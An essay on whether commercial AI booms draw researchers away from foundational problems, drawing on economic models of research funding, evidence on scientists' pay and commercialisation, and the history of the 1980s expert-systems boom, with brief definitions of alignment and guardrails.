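# Do commercial AI booms draw researchers away from unsolved foundational problems?

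## The claim, its terms and its four premises

Commercial booms in artificial intelligence (AI) tend to prompt researchers to complain that money and jobs go to people who can apply what the field already knows, drawing others away from the problems it has not solved. Roger Schank, a Yale computer scientist who had recently started a software company himself, made this complaint on a conference panel in 1984. He said the field had "less and less people working on those hard problems", while the number building applications kept growing. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) printed the discussion.

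The idea is older than AI. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who led American wartime research, argued for public funding of science in a 1945 report, *Science: the Endless Frontier*. The political scientist Donald Stokes, in his lecture *Completing the Bush Model*, found a kind of Gresham's law in the report. In Bush's version, applied research drives out pure research wherever someone tries to mix them, much as bad money drives good money out of circulation. Llion Jones, one of the inventors of the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, made a similar complaint in October 2025. He told an audience that unprecedented money and talent had somehow caused a "narrowing of the research", and he blamed pressure from investors, according to VentureBeat's *Sakana AI's CTO says he's absolutely sick of transformers*.

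Schank was concerned with the number of people, Bush with two kinds of research in the same institution, and Jones with the range of ideas that anyone pursues. One of them could be right and the others wrong. The same worry now extends to AI safety research, where companies need people to prevent problems with their products while the problem of how to direct much more capable systems remains unsolved. Testing any of these claims requires defining its terms carefully.

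### The terms

A *deployment boom* is a few years in which spending on applying an AI technique grows much faster than the number of people trained in it. If training kept pace with spending, the boom would not cause a shortage of trained people. The present boom easily fits this definition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that revenues from the most capable models grew by over 400% in a year. Universities cannot increase the number of doctorates at that rate, because each one takes years to complete. Schank estimated in 1984 that a doctorate in his laboratory took five or six.

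A *foundational problem* is an open question whose answer would apply to many systems and which companies don't have to solve to sell their current products. *Applied work* uses known methods to make a particular system useful, safe or saleable. How thinking works, which Schank regarded as the real subject of AI, is a foundational problem. Getting a program to fill in order forms correctly is applied work, even if it is very difficult.

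The product of the 1980s boom was the *expert system*, a program that reasons from rules drawn from interviews with human specialists. Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* describes how a "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialist, drafted candidate rules, loaded them into a general reasoning program and ran test cases. When an answer was wrong, the engineer traced the chain of rules that had led to it and asked the specialist what to change. XCON, the standard success story, turned customers' requirements for a line of computers into manufacturing configurations, and its initial release used 480 rules.

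In *machine learning*, a program learns its behaviour from data rather than from rules that someone has written down. A *large language model* is a machine-learning model trained on large amounts of text to carry out language tasks such as writing, translating and summarising. It is the technique that companies are selling in the current boom.

In AI safety, *alignment* is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, also use the word for the property a solution would produce, which is a system's propensity to use its abilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. A *guardrail* is a filter, classifier, refusal rule or monitor that limits what a deployed model does without determining what the model aims at. Amer, Kinczel and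 Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, give the usual examples: a list of banned phrases, a classifier that recognises harmful content, a second model that judges the first one's output, and a monitor that inspects each action of a model running code and can stop it. They point out that even perfect enforcement would not establish that anyone had chosen the right policies and purposes. Guardrails differ from alignment in roughly this way. A company can stop a model from printing instructions for a weapon without knowing what the model would try to do if the filter were removed.

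### Foundational does not mean useless

Under these definitions, foundational work can have practical uses and applied work can be deep. The history of science has many examples of both.

Bush's report encouraged people to picture research as a line with basic work at one end and applied work at the other. In *Pasteur's Quadrant*, Stokes (1997) replaced the line with two yes-or-no questions: whether the research seeks fundamental understanding, and whether considerations of use inspire it. Niels Bohr sought to understand the structure of the atom and had no immediate use in mind, though his findings later had major practical effects. Thomas Edison wanted a commercial electric light and did not let his staff spend time on the deeper meaning of what they found along the way. Louis Pasteur sought a fundamental understanding of microbes in order to deal with diseased silkworms, anthrax in sheep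 and cattle, and spoiled milk and wine. Pasteur would belong at both ends of the old line, so Stokes put his work in a separate category, "use-inspired basic research".

The guardrail paper is a fair candidate for that box in AI. Amer and colleagues took a feature of commercial products and asked, in general, when a guardrail can block every forbidden output and let every permitted one through. Suppose that the model can produce any finite string of text. Then a perfect guardrail exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can determine whether any given string breaks the rules. The core of the proof is that a perfect guardrail would provide such an algorithm, because one could search for a prompt that yields the string and then check whether the guardrail blocks it. Some policies are undecidable, such as an idealised rule that judges a program by what it does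 when it runs. For those policies, every guardrail that blocks all the forbidden outputs also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

This result counts as foundational because it applies to every possible guardrail and companies could sell guardrails without it. Still, it is hard to see why anyone would have asked the question if the products didn't exist. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, is harder to classify because it makes products usable and also bears on how a machine could learn what people want.

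*RIP*, in Issues in Science and Technology, goes further than Stokes and argues for abandoning the distinction between basic and applied research altogether. Without that distinction, Schank's complaint would make no sense, because there would not be two kinds of work for people to move between. Abandoning it seems too strong, since Bohr's work is easy enough to tell from Edison's, and most job advertisements are clearly for one kind of work or the other. But the people in Pasteur's box are hard to count, and the answer can depend on how they are classified.

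### Three senses of "pulled away"

The effort that a field puts into its foundations is a product of two numbers:

effort = share of researchers working on foundations × size of the field

A boom changes both, usually in opposite directions. Here is an invented field before a boom, after it, and as it would have been in that later year without the boom.

| | Researchers in the field | Share on foundations | Researchers on foundations |
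|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boom | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| After the boom | 1,000 | 8% | 80 |
| Same later year, no boom | 150 | 60% | 90 |

The share of researchers working on foundations has fallen by a factor of 7.5, and anyone who went to the field's conference before and after the boom would say that hardly anybody did basic work any more. Yet the number of people working on foundations has risen by a third, from 60 to 80, because the field grew tenfold. There is still a loss, since 90 people would be working on foundations without the boom.

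So the field has a *fall in share*, no *fall in number*, and a *loss against the counterfactual* of ten researchers. Only the loss against the counterfactual measures harm that the boom caused. A fall in number is not necessary for such a loss, as the table shows, and it is not sufficient either. Suppose that, without the boom, funding cuts would have left only 40 people working on the field's foundations, and that with the boom 50 stayed. The number would have dropped from 60, but ten more people would be working on foundations than if the boom had not happened.

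Small changes in the assumptions would also turn the loss of ten into a gain. If the field would have had 130 researchers without the boom, rather than 150, 78 would have done foundational work, and the boom would have added two. Or if another 3% of researchers do work of Pasteur's kind and are counted as foundational, the count rises by 30 in the boom field and by only four or five in the smaller one, for a gain of about 15. The arithmetic also doesn't account for quality, and eighty people, many of them newcomers, may get less done than sixty veterans.

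The share and quantity of American spending on basic research have moved in opposite directions. *U.S. R&D expenditures, by type of R&D* (2026), a table from the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), shows basic research falling from 18.8% of all research and development spending in 2010 to an estimated 14.6% in 2024. Over the same period, spending on basic research rose 35%, from $85.3 billion to $115.5 billion in constant 2017 dollars, while total research and development spending grew 75%.

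At 18.8% of the 2024 total, basic research would have received about $149 billion, some $33 billion more than it did, but that difference is not necessarily a loss. About three-quarters of the growth in the total was spending on experimental development, the stage at which firms turn knowledge into products. Without that spending, the total would have been much smaller, and so would 18.8% of it. The direction of the trend also depends on the starting year. NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* reports that basic research rose from 9% of the total in 1953 to 15% in 2023. It also warns that some companies changed their reporting in the 2023 survey, so the latest figures are not fully comparable with earlier ones. These statistics cover basic research in all of science, so they illustrate the arithmetic but are not evidence about AI.

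The three senses require different evidence. A fall in share is the easiest to establish because it requires only a fair sample, such as the papers at one conference or a batch of job advertisements, sorted by the same rule at two dates.

Comparing the number of researchers requires something closer to a census that defines the field the same way both times, and booms change who counts as part of the field. An audience member at Schank's panel, from one of the fifty largest American companies, described its AI group of four and agreed that they knew very little AI. The size of the field depends heavily on whether such people are included. A count of researchers who called their work AI would also have missed some who used other names for it. According to Communications of the ACM, researchers on neural networks, the technique that now dominates AI, continued their work in the 1980s under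 labels such as machine learning and pattern recognition because "AI" had come to mean something else.

A loss against the counterfactual is the hardest to show, because nobody can count the researchers a field would have had without the boom. One can instead compare the field with a neighbouring subject or a country that the boom did not reach, compare it with its own trend from before the boom, or compare what the same people worked on before and after a company hired them. Each comparison depends on an assumption. The neighbouring subject may have lost its own students to the boom, and the old trend might have changed anyway. Following individuals shows what each of them stopped doing, but not whether somebody else filled the vacant post.

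### The four premises

Most of what people offer as evidence for Schank's complaint concerns shares, or numbers at best. What makes the complaint worth worrying about is the counterfactual version, that a boom leaves the hard problems worse off than they would have been. That version needs four premises:

1. Rewards shift to applied work.
2. Capable people are too few to fill both kinds of job.
3. Foundational problems therefore get less work than they would have had.
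4. Applied work does not make up the loss.

The claim is true only if all four premises are. If any of them fails, either the boom has not drawn work away from foundational problems, or it has done so without slowing progress on them in the end. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole claim only about 41%.

The premise about rewards is that applied jobs improve faster than foundational ones during a boom. People will then leave foundational work even if its grants and salaries also rise, as they may well do. Evidence that foundational pay, positions, equipment and status had kept pace would refute the premise. Figures for total research spending would not be enough, because a funder can have plenty of money for research and still be unable to match a company's salary.

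At the 1984 panel, Ron Ohlander of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, described this scarcity. He said that a new industry had grown up with no engineers of its own, so scientists who would otherwise have been doing research were filling the gap. An audience member agreed that applications had drawn away people with doctorates, but said that they had also created a new class of practitioners, trained on the job or to master's level, who would never have become researchers. If people like that fill most of the applied posts, the scarcity premise fails, and a field can grow enormously without losing many of its foundational researchers. In the invented field above, the boom creates 860 more applied researchers than there would otherwise have been, while foundational research loses ten. Figures on where applied staff came from, and what they would have done instead, are more direct evidence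 on this premise than any count of vacancies.

Shifted rewards and a shortage of researchers do not necessarily lead to less foundational work, so the premise that they do needs its own evidence. A boom also makes a subject famous, and some of the students it attracts will care more about the open problems than about the products. Departments may refill the posts that people leave. The premise fails if foundational effort ends up at least as large as it would have been without the boom, however many individuals left. It also fails, as a claim about booms, if the effort shrank for some unrelated reason, such as a change of intellectual fashion or a string of disappointing results.

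Applied work might also advance foundational research. M. Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at *Science* who sat on the same panel, raised this possibility with the example of the steam engine. Engineers with an immediate problem to solve had to understand heat and work, and the result was thermodynamics. Stokes gives an example on each side. Irving Langmuir became fascinated by the surfaces of electronic components that General Electric was manufacturing. No scientist had seen these surfaces before industry produced them, and Langmuir won a Nobel Prize for working out their physics. Edison heated a filament in a vacuum, observed an effect that now bears his name, wrote it down in his notebook and went on with his work. Stokes suggests that Edison might have shared in the credit for discovering the electron if he had stopped to consider what the effect meant.

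Both men came across something new while making a product, but only one investigated it. Showing that products raise interesting puzzles is therefore not enough to refute the fourth premise. Someone must also have the time and inclination to pursue those puzzles, and the answers must contribute at least as much as the researchers drawn away from foundational problems would have found.

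## Why a boom draws researchers to applied work

Even without a boom, companies have reasons to spend little on foundational research. The economist Richard Nelson described some of these reasons in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), and Kenneth Arrow made the argument more general in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Research produces information, which is hard to sell because buyers can't judge its worth until they have seen it, and by then they already have it for free.

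Arrow gives the example of a metal that is found to resist high heat. With a patent, the discoverer might be able to charge everyone who uses the metal for that purpose. But an inventor who then tests chemically related metals is also using the discovery, and so is anyone who benefits from what he finds. No workable patent law would let the discoverer charge all of them. Arrow expected companies to invest too little in research of every kind, and to neglect basic research most, because its results are useful only as an input to more research.

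Nelson emphasised that successful basic research often has practical value in many fields. Most companies work in only a few, so they can use less of what they find than a company with many product lines can. Du Pont, for example, let the chemist Wallace Carothers explore a new field because it expected almost any breakthrough there to be useful, and his work eventually led to nylon.

Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde (2019), in *Back to Basics*, estimated the size of the problem from French companies' research spending between 2000 and 2006. Companies active in more industries devoted a larger share of their research to basic work, as Nelson's argument implies. In the economic model they fitted to the data, companies failed to capture 68% of the benefits that basic research spreads across industries. The total amount of research was not far from the ideal, and the main problem was that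 companies did too little basic research and too much applied. A flat subsidy for all research would worsen the excess of applied research, and the best policy in the model subsidises basic research by 49% and applied research by 11%. Those percentages depend on the model's assumptions, but critics of AI booms describe the same imbalance.

The neglect that Arrow described is permanent, so it can't by itself explain what changes during a boom, when a technique becomes valuable. His argument also doesn't explain why universities should do the neglected research, since a government could pay companies to do it. Nelson came to think that this kind of explanation was incomplete. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), he wrote that one cannot understand university research merely as a response to market failure.

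### The price of a scientist's freedom

In *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) explain both the role of universities and the effect of a rise in commercial value. They set Arrow's problem aside by assuming that a company can own an idea at any stage. In their model, universities and companies differ in who decides what a scientist works on.

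A product requires several stages of research, and each must succeed before the next can begin. The finished product is worth V. At each stage, the scientist can follow a practical path, which succeeds with probability p, or an alternative path, which she may find more interesting but which does nothing for the product. She learns which path she prefers only after seeing the problem, and she prefers the practical one with probability α.

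A university pays her R, which is what she could earn in another profession, and lets her choose. A company always puts her on the practical path. Working on the path she likes less costs her z in lost satisfaction, and this happens with probability 1 − α, so the company has to pay R + (1 − α)z to recruit her. If Π is the value of completing the current stage, the expected payoffs are:

free scientist: αpΠ − R

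directed scientist: pΠ − R − (1 − α)z

Directing the scientist raises the expected return by (1 − α)pΠ and her wage by (1 − α)z, so it is worthwhile exactly when pΠ is greater than z. When the product is many stages away, Π is small because so much can still go wrong, and letting her choose what to work on is better. Near the end, Π is large, and the extra wage matters less than making sure she works on the product.

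Suppose a product takes two stages, with p = 0.5, α = 0.5, z = 20 and R = 5. A free scientist costs 5 and a directed one costs 15. If the product is worth 100, directing the scientist in the last stage yields 0.5 × 100 − 15 = 35, while leaving her free yields 0.25 × 100 − 5 = 20. A company should therefore run the last stage, which makes completing the first stage worth 35. With Π = 35, the first stage yields 2.5 with direction and 3.75 without it. The table also gives results for a product worth 200.

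| Value of the product | Last stage, free | Last stage, directed | First stage, free | First stage, directed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 35 | 3.75 | 2.5 |
| 200 | 45 | 85 | 16.25 | 27.5 |

The early research is better left free when the product is worth 100 and better directed when it is worth 200, with the switch at 110. Only the market for the product changes, while the scientist's abilities and tastes stay the same.

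A company may step in even sooner. With these numbers, it can profit from the first stage once the product is worth more than 90, so between 90 and 110 it would want to take over research that is worth more in a university. Aghion and colleagues examine the extreme case, in which a university sells an idea as soon as any company will bid for it. In one of their examples, a product needs eight stages, and the best plan keeps the first three in a university. Selling as early as possible keeps only one there and cuts the chance of ever finishing the product from 7.8% to 4.4%. The company has to pay higher wages, so it hires only about two scientists for the second stage. The example favors universities, because it assumes that academic scientists cost nothing.

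All these results rest on the assumption that the alternative path is worthless, which is the point in dispute. If the problems Schank wanted people to work on led nowhere, moving those people to products would be no loss.

Later in the paper, Aghion and his co-authors drop the assumption and suppose that work on the alternative path might produce a revolutionary idea, which opens up new lines of research. The expected value of those new lines is B. Directing the scientist is then best for society only if pΠ is greater than z + B. In the example with a product worth 200, pΠ at the first stage is 42.5 and z is 20, so she should be free if B exceeds 22.5, as it would with a one-in-ten chance of opening up research worth more than 225.

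The company would direct her anyway. The new lines start so far from a product that they lose money at the wages a company pays, and under the model's assumptions the company can't sell them back to a university for close to their full value. But a bigger boom also strengthens the case for directing her. If the product were worth 400, B would have to exceed 72.5. Whether the boom does harm depends on B, which nobody can measure in advance. Arrow gave a reason not to set B at zero. Researchers at the start of an inquiry can't yet tell which lines are promising, so they do better to try a wide variety.

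The model also suggests that counting people who change jobs would miss part of the effect. Some companies give their researchers a lot of freedom. Aghion and his co-authors mention 3M and Google, which reportedly gave certain employees a day a week for their own interests. In an extension of the model, a manager can direct a scientist only after making the effort to learn which path is practical, and that effort becomes more worthwhile as the value of the next stage rises. A company laboratory could therefore give its researchers considerable freedom while products are far off and take it away once they are close, without anyone changing employer.

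However, the model cannot be used to study scarcity, because it assumes an infinite pool of potential scientists. In the model, companies can hire any number of them without leaving universities short.

### Pay and the supply of researchers

If scientists value freedom, they should accept lower pay to get it. Comparing salaries across different people can hide this trade-off, because the best scientists can often get both. Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this problem by surveying 66 biologists who had several job offers at once, 166 in total, and comparing the offers made to the same person. Jobs that allowed publication in scientific journals paid about 25% less than jobs that did not. The difference disappeared when he compared salaries without accounting for who had received each offer.

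The estimate is less solid than it looks, because fewer than a tenth of the offers, about a dozen jobs, prohibited publication. The discount was also smaller, and only marginally significant, when Stern left out academic posts. Permission to publish is also a limited freedom, since a company can choose the topic and still let its employees publish. Permission to continue one's earlier research is closer to what the model describes. Jobs that allowed this also paid less, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Stern controlled for the type of employer.

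The discount also varies widely around the average. Roach and Sauermann, in *The Price of Silence*, surveyed 1,400 junior life scientists and found that some would give up publishing without asking for more pay. For *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering and found others who were unwilling to give it up. Aghion and his co-authors point out that Stern's method can't put a price on the freedom of the most committed scientists, because they never apply for the company jobs.

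These differences affect how much a boom harms foundational research. A modest rise in company pay will mostly attract people who care little about their freedom. In *A taste for science?*, Roach and Sauermann (2010) found that doctoral students who preferred industry had a weaker taste for academic science and more interest in work close to a product. Many of them would probably have done applied work anyway. As the pay gap widens, it starts to attract people who had been keen to stay, and each departure is likely to do more harm.

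Whether anyone can replace them depends on the supply of scientists and engineers, which responds little to higher wages. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used American wage survey data to study the effects of increased government research spending. Most research spending pays for salaries, so with supply slow to grow, a significant fraction of the extra money went into raises, particularly in fields related to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, did not get these raises, according to a journalist's account, *rerouting the pork barrel*. This makes a general rise in engineers' pay a less likely explanation for the result. Goolsbee calculated that conventional estimates of the effects of research subsidies could be 30% to 50%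 too high because they ignore the rise in wages.

Goolsbee was concerned that government spending made research more expensive for companies. In a commercial boom, companies would instead make research more expensive for universities and public funders. A grant of $1 million a year pays for ten researchers at $100,000 each. If competition from companies raises the going salary to $150,000, the same grant pays for fewer than seven. The funder then gets a third less work on foundational problems, even though its budget and its interest in them haven't fallen.

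More money can't quickly solve a shortage of researchers. In the 1980s, an official at the Pentagon's research agency found that he had more money than researchers to spend it on. Freeman and Salzman describe an older model of the market for engineers in which the time needed for study creates a cycle. When demand jumps, wages rise and more students enrol, but they graduate only years later. By then demand may have fallen, so wages and enrolments drop again. This delay was also one of the concerns of later critics of research subsidies. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, argued that American policymakers encouraged companies to hire scientists without asking whether universities would train more.

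The scarcity premise is therefore strongest in the first several years of a boom and weaker afterwards. Those years may still make up most of a deployment boom. The cycle could even help foundational research eventually, if students who trained for the boom graduate when companies no longer want them, though it's unclear whether they would be good at foundational work.

Pay can also redirect the effort of people who stay in their jobs. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained how in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), a theoretical paper about employees with several tasks, some of them hard to measure. Suppose a researcher divides her week between a product feature and an open problem. Her employer can measure how the feature affects sales, but a year of good work on the open problem may look much the same from outside as a year of bad work.

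A researcher on a fixed salary might divide her time sensibly between a product feature and an open problem because she cares about both. If her employer pays a bonus for the feature, she gains more from each hour she spends on it, so she takes hours from the open problem. If that problem matters enough, her employer would do better to offer no bonus. The standard example is a teacher who is paid according to test scores and neglects whatever the test leaves out.

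A boom increases the rewards for measurable work through bonuses, shares and consulting fees, some of which are also available to university staff. But these rewards draw researchers away from open problems only if product work competes with those problems for the same time and attention. If product work helps with an open problem, a bonus for it may benefit both. Researchers studying the life sciences have tried to find out whether the two kinds of work compete or help each other.

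### What happened to life scientists

Biology had its own commercial boom after Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed in 1973 how to transfer genes between organisms. Few people knew the new techniques well. In *Star Scientists and Institutional Transformation* (1996), Lynne Zucker and Michael Darby identified 327 "star" scientists by the number of genetic-sequence discoveries they had reported. The stars made up less than 1% of the scientists in the main database of sequences but accounted for about 17% of the articles.

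Companies had good reason to want academic stars. For an average company, five articles written jointly by its scientists and a star were associated with about five more products in development and 860 more employees. This small group, in demand from both companies and universities, nearly fits the scarcity premise. Yet the articles that stars wrote with or for companies were cited more than their other articles, and more than the articles of stars without such ties.

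In *The Impact of Academic Patenting on the Rate, Quality and Direction of (Public) Research Output* (2009), Pierre Azoulay, Waverly Ding and Toby Stuart followed the careers of 3,862 academic life scientists. Scientists who patent tend to be productive already, so the researchers gave more weight to comparisons between people who had seemed similarly likely to patent. Those who patented went on to publish more, and the quality of their papers did not suffer. However, there were signs that they had moved towards questions of commercial interest.

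In *Commercializing Science* (2010), Andrew Toole and Dirk Czarnitzki found that life scientists' academic research suffered when they started or joined companies. They identified these scientists from the records of a federal grant programme for small businesses and compared them with randomly selected peers. They estimated that the resulting "brain drain" had a non-trivial effect on the research that universities and other non-profit institutions produced.

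These results may differ because some kinds of commercial work take more of a scientist's time than others. A patent can come out of research she was going to do anyway, and the paperwork takes limited time. Starting a company can take years. Working with an established company falls somewhere in between, and may bring money, equipment and skilled colleagues. How much a boom reduces academic research would then depend on which of these activities it leads scientists to take up.

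Selection may explain the more positive findings. If the stars took their most promising ideas to companies, those articles would have done well wherever they were written. Citations and publications are also poor measures of foundational work. A biologist who used to write four papers a year, three of them on basic questions, might now write six, with two on basic questions. Her output would have risen by half while her foundational work fell by a third. The shift in topics that Azoulay, Ding and Stuart found is the most direct evidence here on the worry critics have about AI booms, and it modestly supports them.

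### Equipment, prestige and students

Some researchers would move to a company without a raise. In Roach and Sauermann's 2010 study, students who preferred industry cared more about both salary and access to resources than those who preferred academia. In *What Makes Them Tick?* (2008), Sauermann and Cohen examined data on more than 11,000 industrial scientists and engineers and found that motives besides pay, such as a desire for intellectual challenge, also affected their innovative performance. A company that wants good research therefore has a reason to offer interesting problems.

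In AI, the resources include computing power and the data that companies collect from their users. Someone who wants to study the largest models may have to work for a company that owns one, or ask it for access. Equipment can also determine what researchers work on after they join a company. In the model of academic freedom, a company steers researchers onto the practical path by buying laboratory equipment that suits only that path. An AI company could do the same by reserving its computing budget for the next product.

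This control can reach beyond a company's own staff. Nelson assumed in 1959 that nobody could patent the findings of basic research, but later admitted he was wrong. He warned that the owners of such patents can decide who builds on the science, and that some had used this power to keep competing researchers out. A company can do the same without a patent by keeping its data or models to itself.

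Prestige affects what researchers work on even in universities that let them choose freely. Scientists may choose the alternative path partly because their colleagues admire it. During a boom, more of the citations and invitations may go to people working on the profitable technique. In the model, this would raise α, the probability that a free scientist prefers the practical path. If α rose from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example above, free scientists would choose the alternative path one time in ten instead of half the time. The wage a company needs to offer would also fall, from 15 to 7, because its scientists would rarely mind being told what to do. Academic freedom does little to protect unfashionable problems when academics favor the same work as companies. Aghion and his co-authors left open whether rewards based on citations focus scientists on the right projects or just create bandwagons.

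Students may be the most susceptible, since they have not yet invested years in another topic. A doctoral student who starts at the height of a boom has an obvious reason to choose the technique companies are hiring for. If her professors have left for those companies, as many AI professors later did, fewer people remain to suggest other topics. A count of researchers who left foundational work won't include her, because she never started it. Her choice is a loss to foundational work only if she would otherwise have pursued it.

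## The expert-systems boom of the 1980s: money, jobs and the complaints of researchers

The boom that Schank complained about grew out of a change in what AI researchers thought intelligence required. Early programs relied on general methods of reasoning, which turned out to be of little use without much knowledge of the subject. At Stanford, Edward Feigenbaum chose subjects so narrow that a few specialists could supply the knowledge. His first expert system, Dendral, worked out the likely structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. It took almost ten years to develop, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of American government support for computing.

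Mycin, a later Stanford program that helped doctors diagnose blood infections, kept its medical rules separate from the part that reasoned with them. Feigenbaum's group could therefore remove the medical rules and keep the rest as a "shell", to which other people could add rules for another subject. Companies could sell shells to customers in any industry.

John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed XCON for the manufacturer DEC to configure computers to order. A rule in such a program might be to add a cabinet if the order includes a disk drive and no cabinet has room for it. The program finds a rule whose conditions match the order, carries it out and checks the rules again, because the new cabinet may need a cable or a power supply. It stops when no rule applies. DEC estimated that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

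Expert systems needed skilled staff to keep their rules up to date. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems, according to Communications of the ACM. At an assumed $100,000 each, they would have cost about $6 million a year, which was good value for DEC. A company that saved only $2 million a year with expert systems could not have afforded such a team, and most companies struggled to find people with the skills.

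AI researchers called this problem the *knowledge-acquisition bottleneck*, the slow, costly work of getting rules out of experts and into a program. A program that learned from data, or one that took general advice in terms a person would use, might have removed much of that work. But nobody yet knew how to build one that was good enough, so companies hired knowledge engineers to do the work by hand.

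### Where the money came from

The private market was small at first. In *Selected Case Studies in Information Technology Research and Development* (1985), the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, cited estimates that industry had spent $66 million to $75 million on AI products in 1983. Many experts thought even those figures were based on too broad a definition of AI. Investors had put at least $16 million into new expert-system companies, which drew their people and ideas from a few leading universities and research centres.

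Many of the founders were prominent researchers. John McDermott started a company, and Feigenbaum co-founded three. Two more companies came out of MIT to sell expensive workstations designed for Lisp, a programming language popular in AI.

Governments soon committed much larger sums. In 1981, Japan began its Fifth Generation project, in which the state, universities and companies set out to make AI a reality by 1992. Feigenbaum presented the project as a major economic threat and called for an American expert-systems programme comparable to the space shuttle programme. He had a commercial interest in such a programme, since two of his companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, sold expert-system software. Britain responded to Japan with the Alvey programme, which planned to spend about $100 million over five years on software engineering. This was roughly a fifth of its effort, which suggests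 a total cost of around $500 million.

The American reply came from DARPA, whose *Strategic Computing* (October 1983) announced a plan for a new generation of "machine intelligence technology". The agency planned to spend $600 million in the first five years. Roland and Shiman (2002), in a history also titled *Strategic Computing*, which DARPA originally commissioned, put the extra spending on computer research between 1983 and 1993 at $1 billion.

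DARPA promised the armed services a driverless land vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help commanders manage a battle. About 60% of the money was for industry, and more than 20 of the 30 main contractors working on software or AI were established defence companies. But the plan also included money to train more graduate students in AI, and its goals depended on scientific breakthroughs that nobody could schedule.

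Some researchers had already turned to companies because public money was short. In *If It Works, It's Not AI*, a thesis on the AI companies of the 1980s, Phillips (1999) found that DARPA's support for AI research began to decline in the late 1970s. The agency had also moved from funding institutions and individuals to funding specific projects. Peter Hart, for example, lost DARPA's support for his work on a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. He took up expert systems, ran an AI laboratory for the oil-services company Schlumberger, and started his own company in 1983.

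Hart might not have been able to continue his robot research even if he had stayed out of industry, so counting him as a foundational researcher whom the boom drew away would exaggerate the loss. It is unclear how many others were in his position. The National Research Council describes a milder change in the 1970s, in which the leading universities kept most of their DARPA money but had to write more reports and produce more tangible results.

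Money from the boom also funded at least one large attempt at a foundational problem. Doug Lenat's Cyc project aimed to give a program enough everyday knowledge to learn the rest by reading books and newspapers. Lenat expected that writing down an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years. An American industrial consortium set up to counter Japan supported the project. Companies could sell expert systems without solving this problem, but a solution would have been useful almost everywhere. Cyc did not achieve its goal, but it is hard to imagine anyone funding it in a decade with less interest in AI.

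### What researchers complained about

John McCarthy, who had given artificial intelligence its name, thought that too few people were doing basic research in the field. In the winter of 1983, as president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, he published a message to members titled "Artificial Intelligence Needs More Emphasis on Basic Research" (AI Magazine, 1983).

In *To do as president* (1983), his notes for the presidency, McCarthy wrote that sponsors were distorting the field but that "it's really more our fault than theirs". He wanted researchers to spend less time on demonstrations and debugging tools. He also thought basic research was scarce partly because it was hard to tell whether a given piece of it had made progress. Holmström and Milgrom described the same difficulty, which would exist even without a boom.

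By September 1984, McCarthy was more alarmed. In a draft announcement, *Basic research in AI committee* (1984), he wrote that Congress had just eliminated DARPA's $21 million for basic AI research. As he understood it, Congress reasoned that AI had become a usable technology, so the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder of basic science, should take over the research. He thought the NSF was very unlikely to find the money. Figures in the Office of Technology Assessment's study support his doubt, since the NSF was spending only $5 million to $6 million a year on AI.

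A boom could also harm foundational research if funders see products on the market, conclude that the science is finished or that somebody else will pay for it, and stop funding it. This could happen even if no researchers left for better salaries. McCarthy found few companies, if any, that were paying for basic work. He argued that they needed it themselves, since a company without any basic research would struggle to judge which projects were feasible.

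McCarthy wrote that something similar had happened in the early 1970s, when sponsors diverted promising research into "practical projects" meant to produce results in two or three years. Some researchers quietly continued their basic work on the side. A decade later, that work was much better known than the practical projects, most of which had been forgotten, and it had contributed more to commercial AI.

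McCarthy gave no examples, which makes the claim hard to check. Mycin fits it poorly, because Feigenbaum's group started it in 1972 for a practical medical purpose, and the shell that came out of it helped to create an industry. People may also remember the projects that succeeded and decide afterwards that those were the basic ones. The pressure towards applications in the early 1970s came from politics. In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress restricted the military to research with a direct and apparent military use, and there was almost no AI industry at the time. If McCarthy was right about those years, funders can push a field towards applications without a commercial boom.

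Schank made his complaint at the association's conference in August 1984, a month before McCarthy's draft. He said that science had become "the least appealing job on the market", according to the transcript by McDermott and colleagues. Joining a start-up or doing contract work for a large company was easier than setting up a university laboratory. Schank was also the source of the DARPA official's remark about having more money than researchers. He explained that the agency could pay for more posts but not raise salaries to compete with companies.

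The audience heard the official's remark second-hand, but it supports both the reward premise and the scarcity premise. Schank also worried about people who stayed in research. He feared that newcomers would think a doctorate meant building another expert system. He had heard that the conference was accepting only completed work, which would exclude unformed ideas, but he admitted he didn't know whether this was true.

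Schank had a new software company and hoped to profit from the boom he was complaining about. He told the audience that he divided himself between products and science. This doesn't discredit him much, because a founder who wanted to help his business would have had more reason to praise the field than to announce its "dark ages". The panelist B. Chandrasekaran, who introduced himself as one of the few academics not in business, was more optimistic. He expected the next four or five years to be some of the most exciting in research, and hoped that expert systems would become a separate business and leave AI to the researchers.

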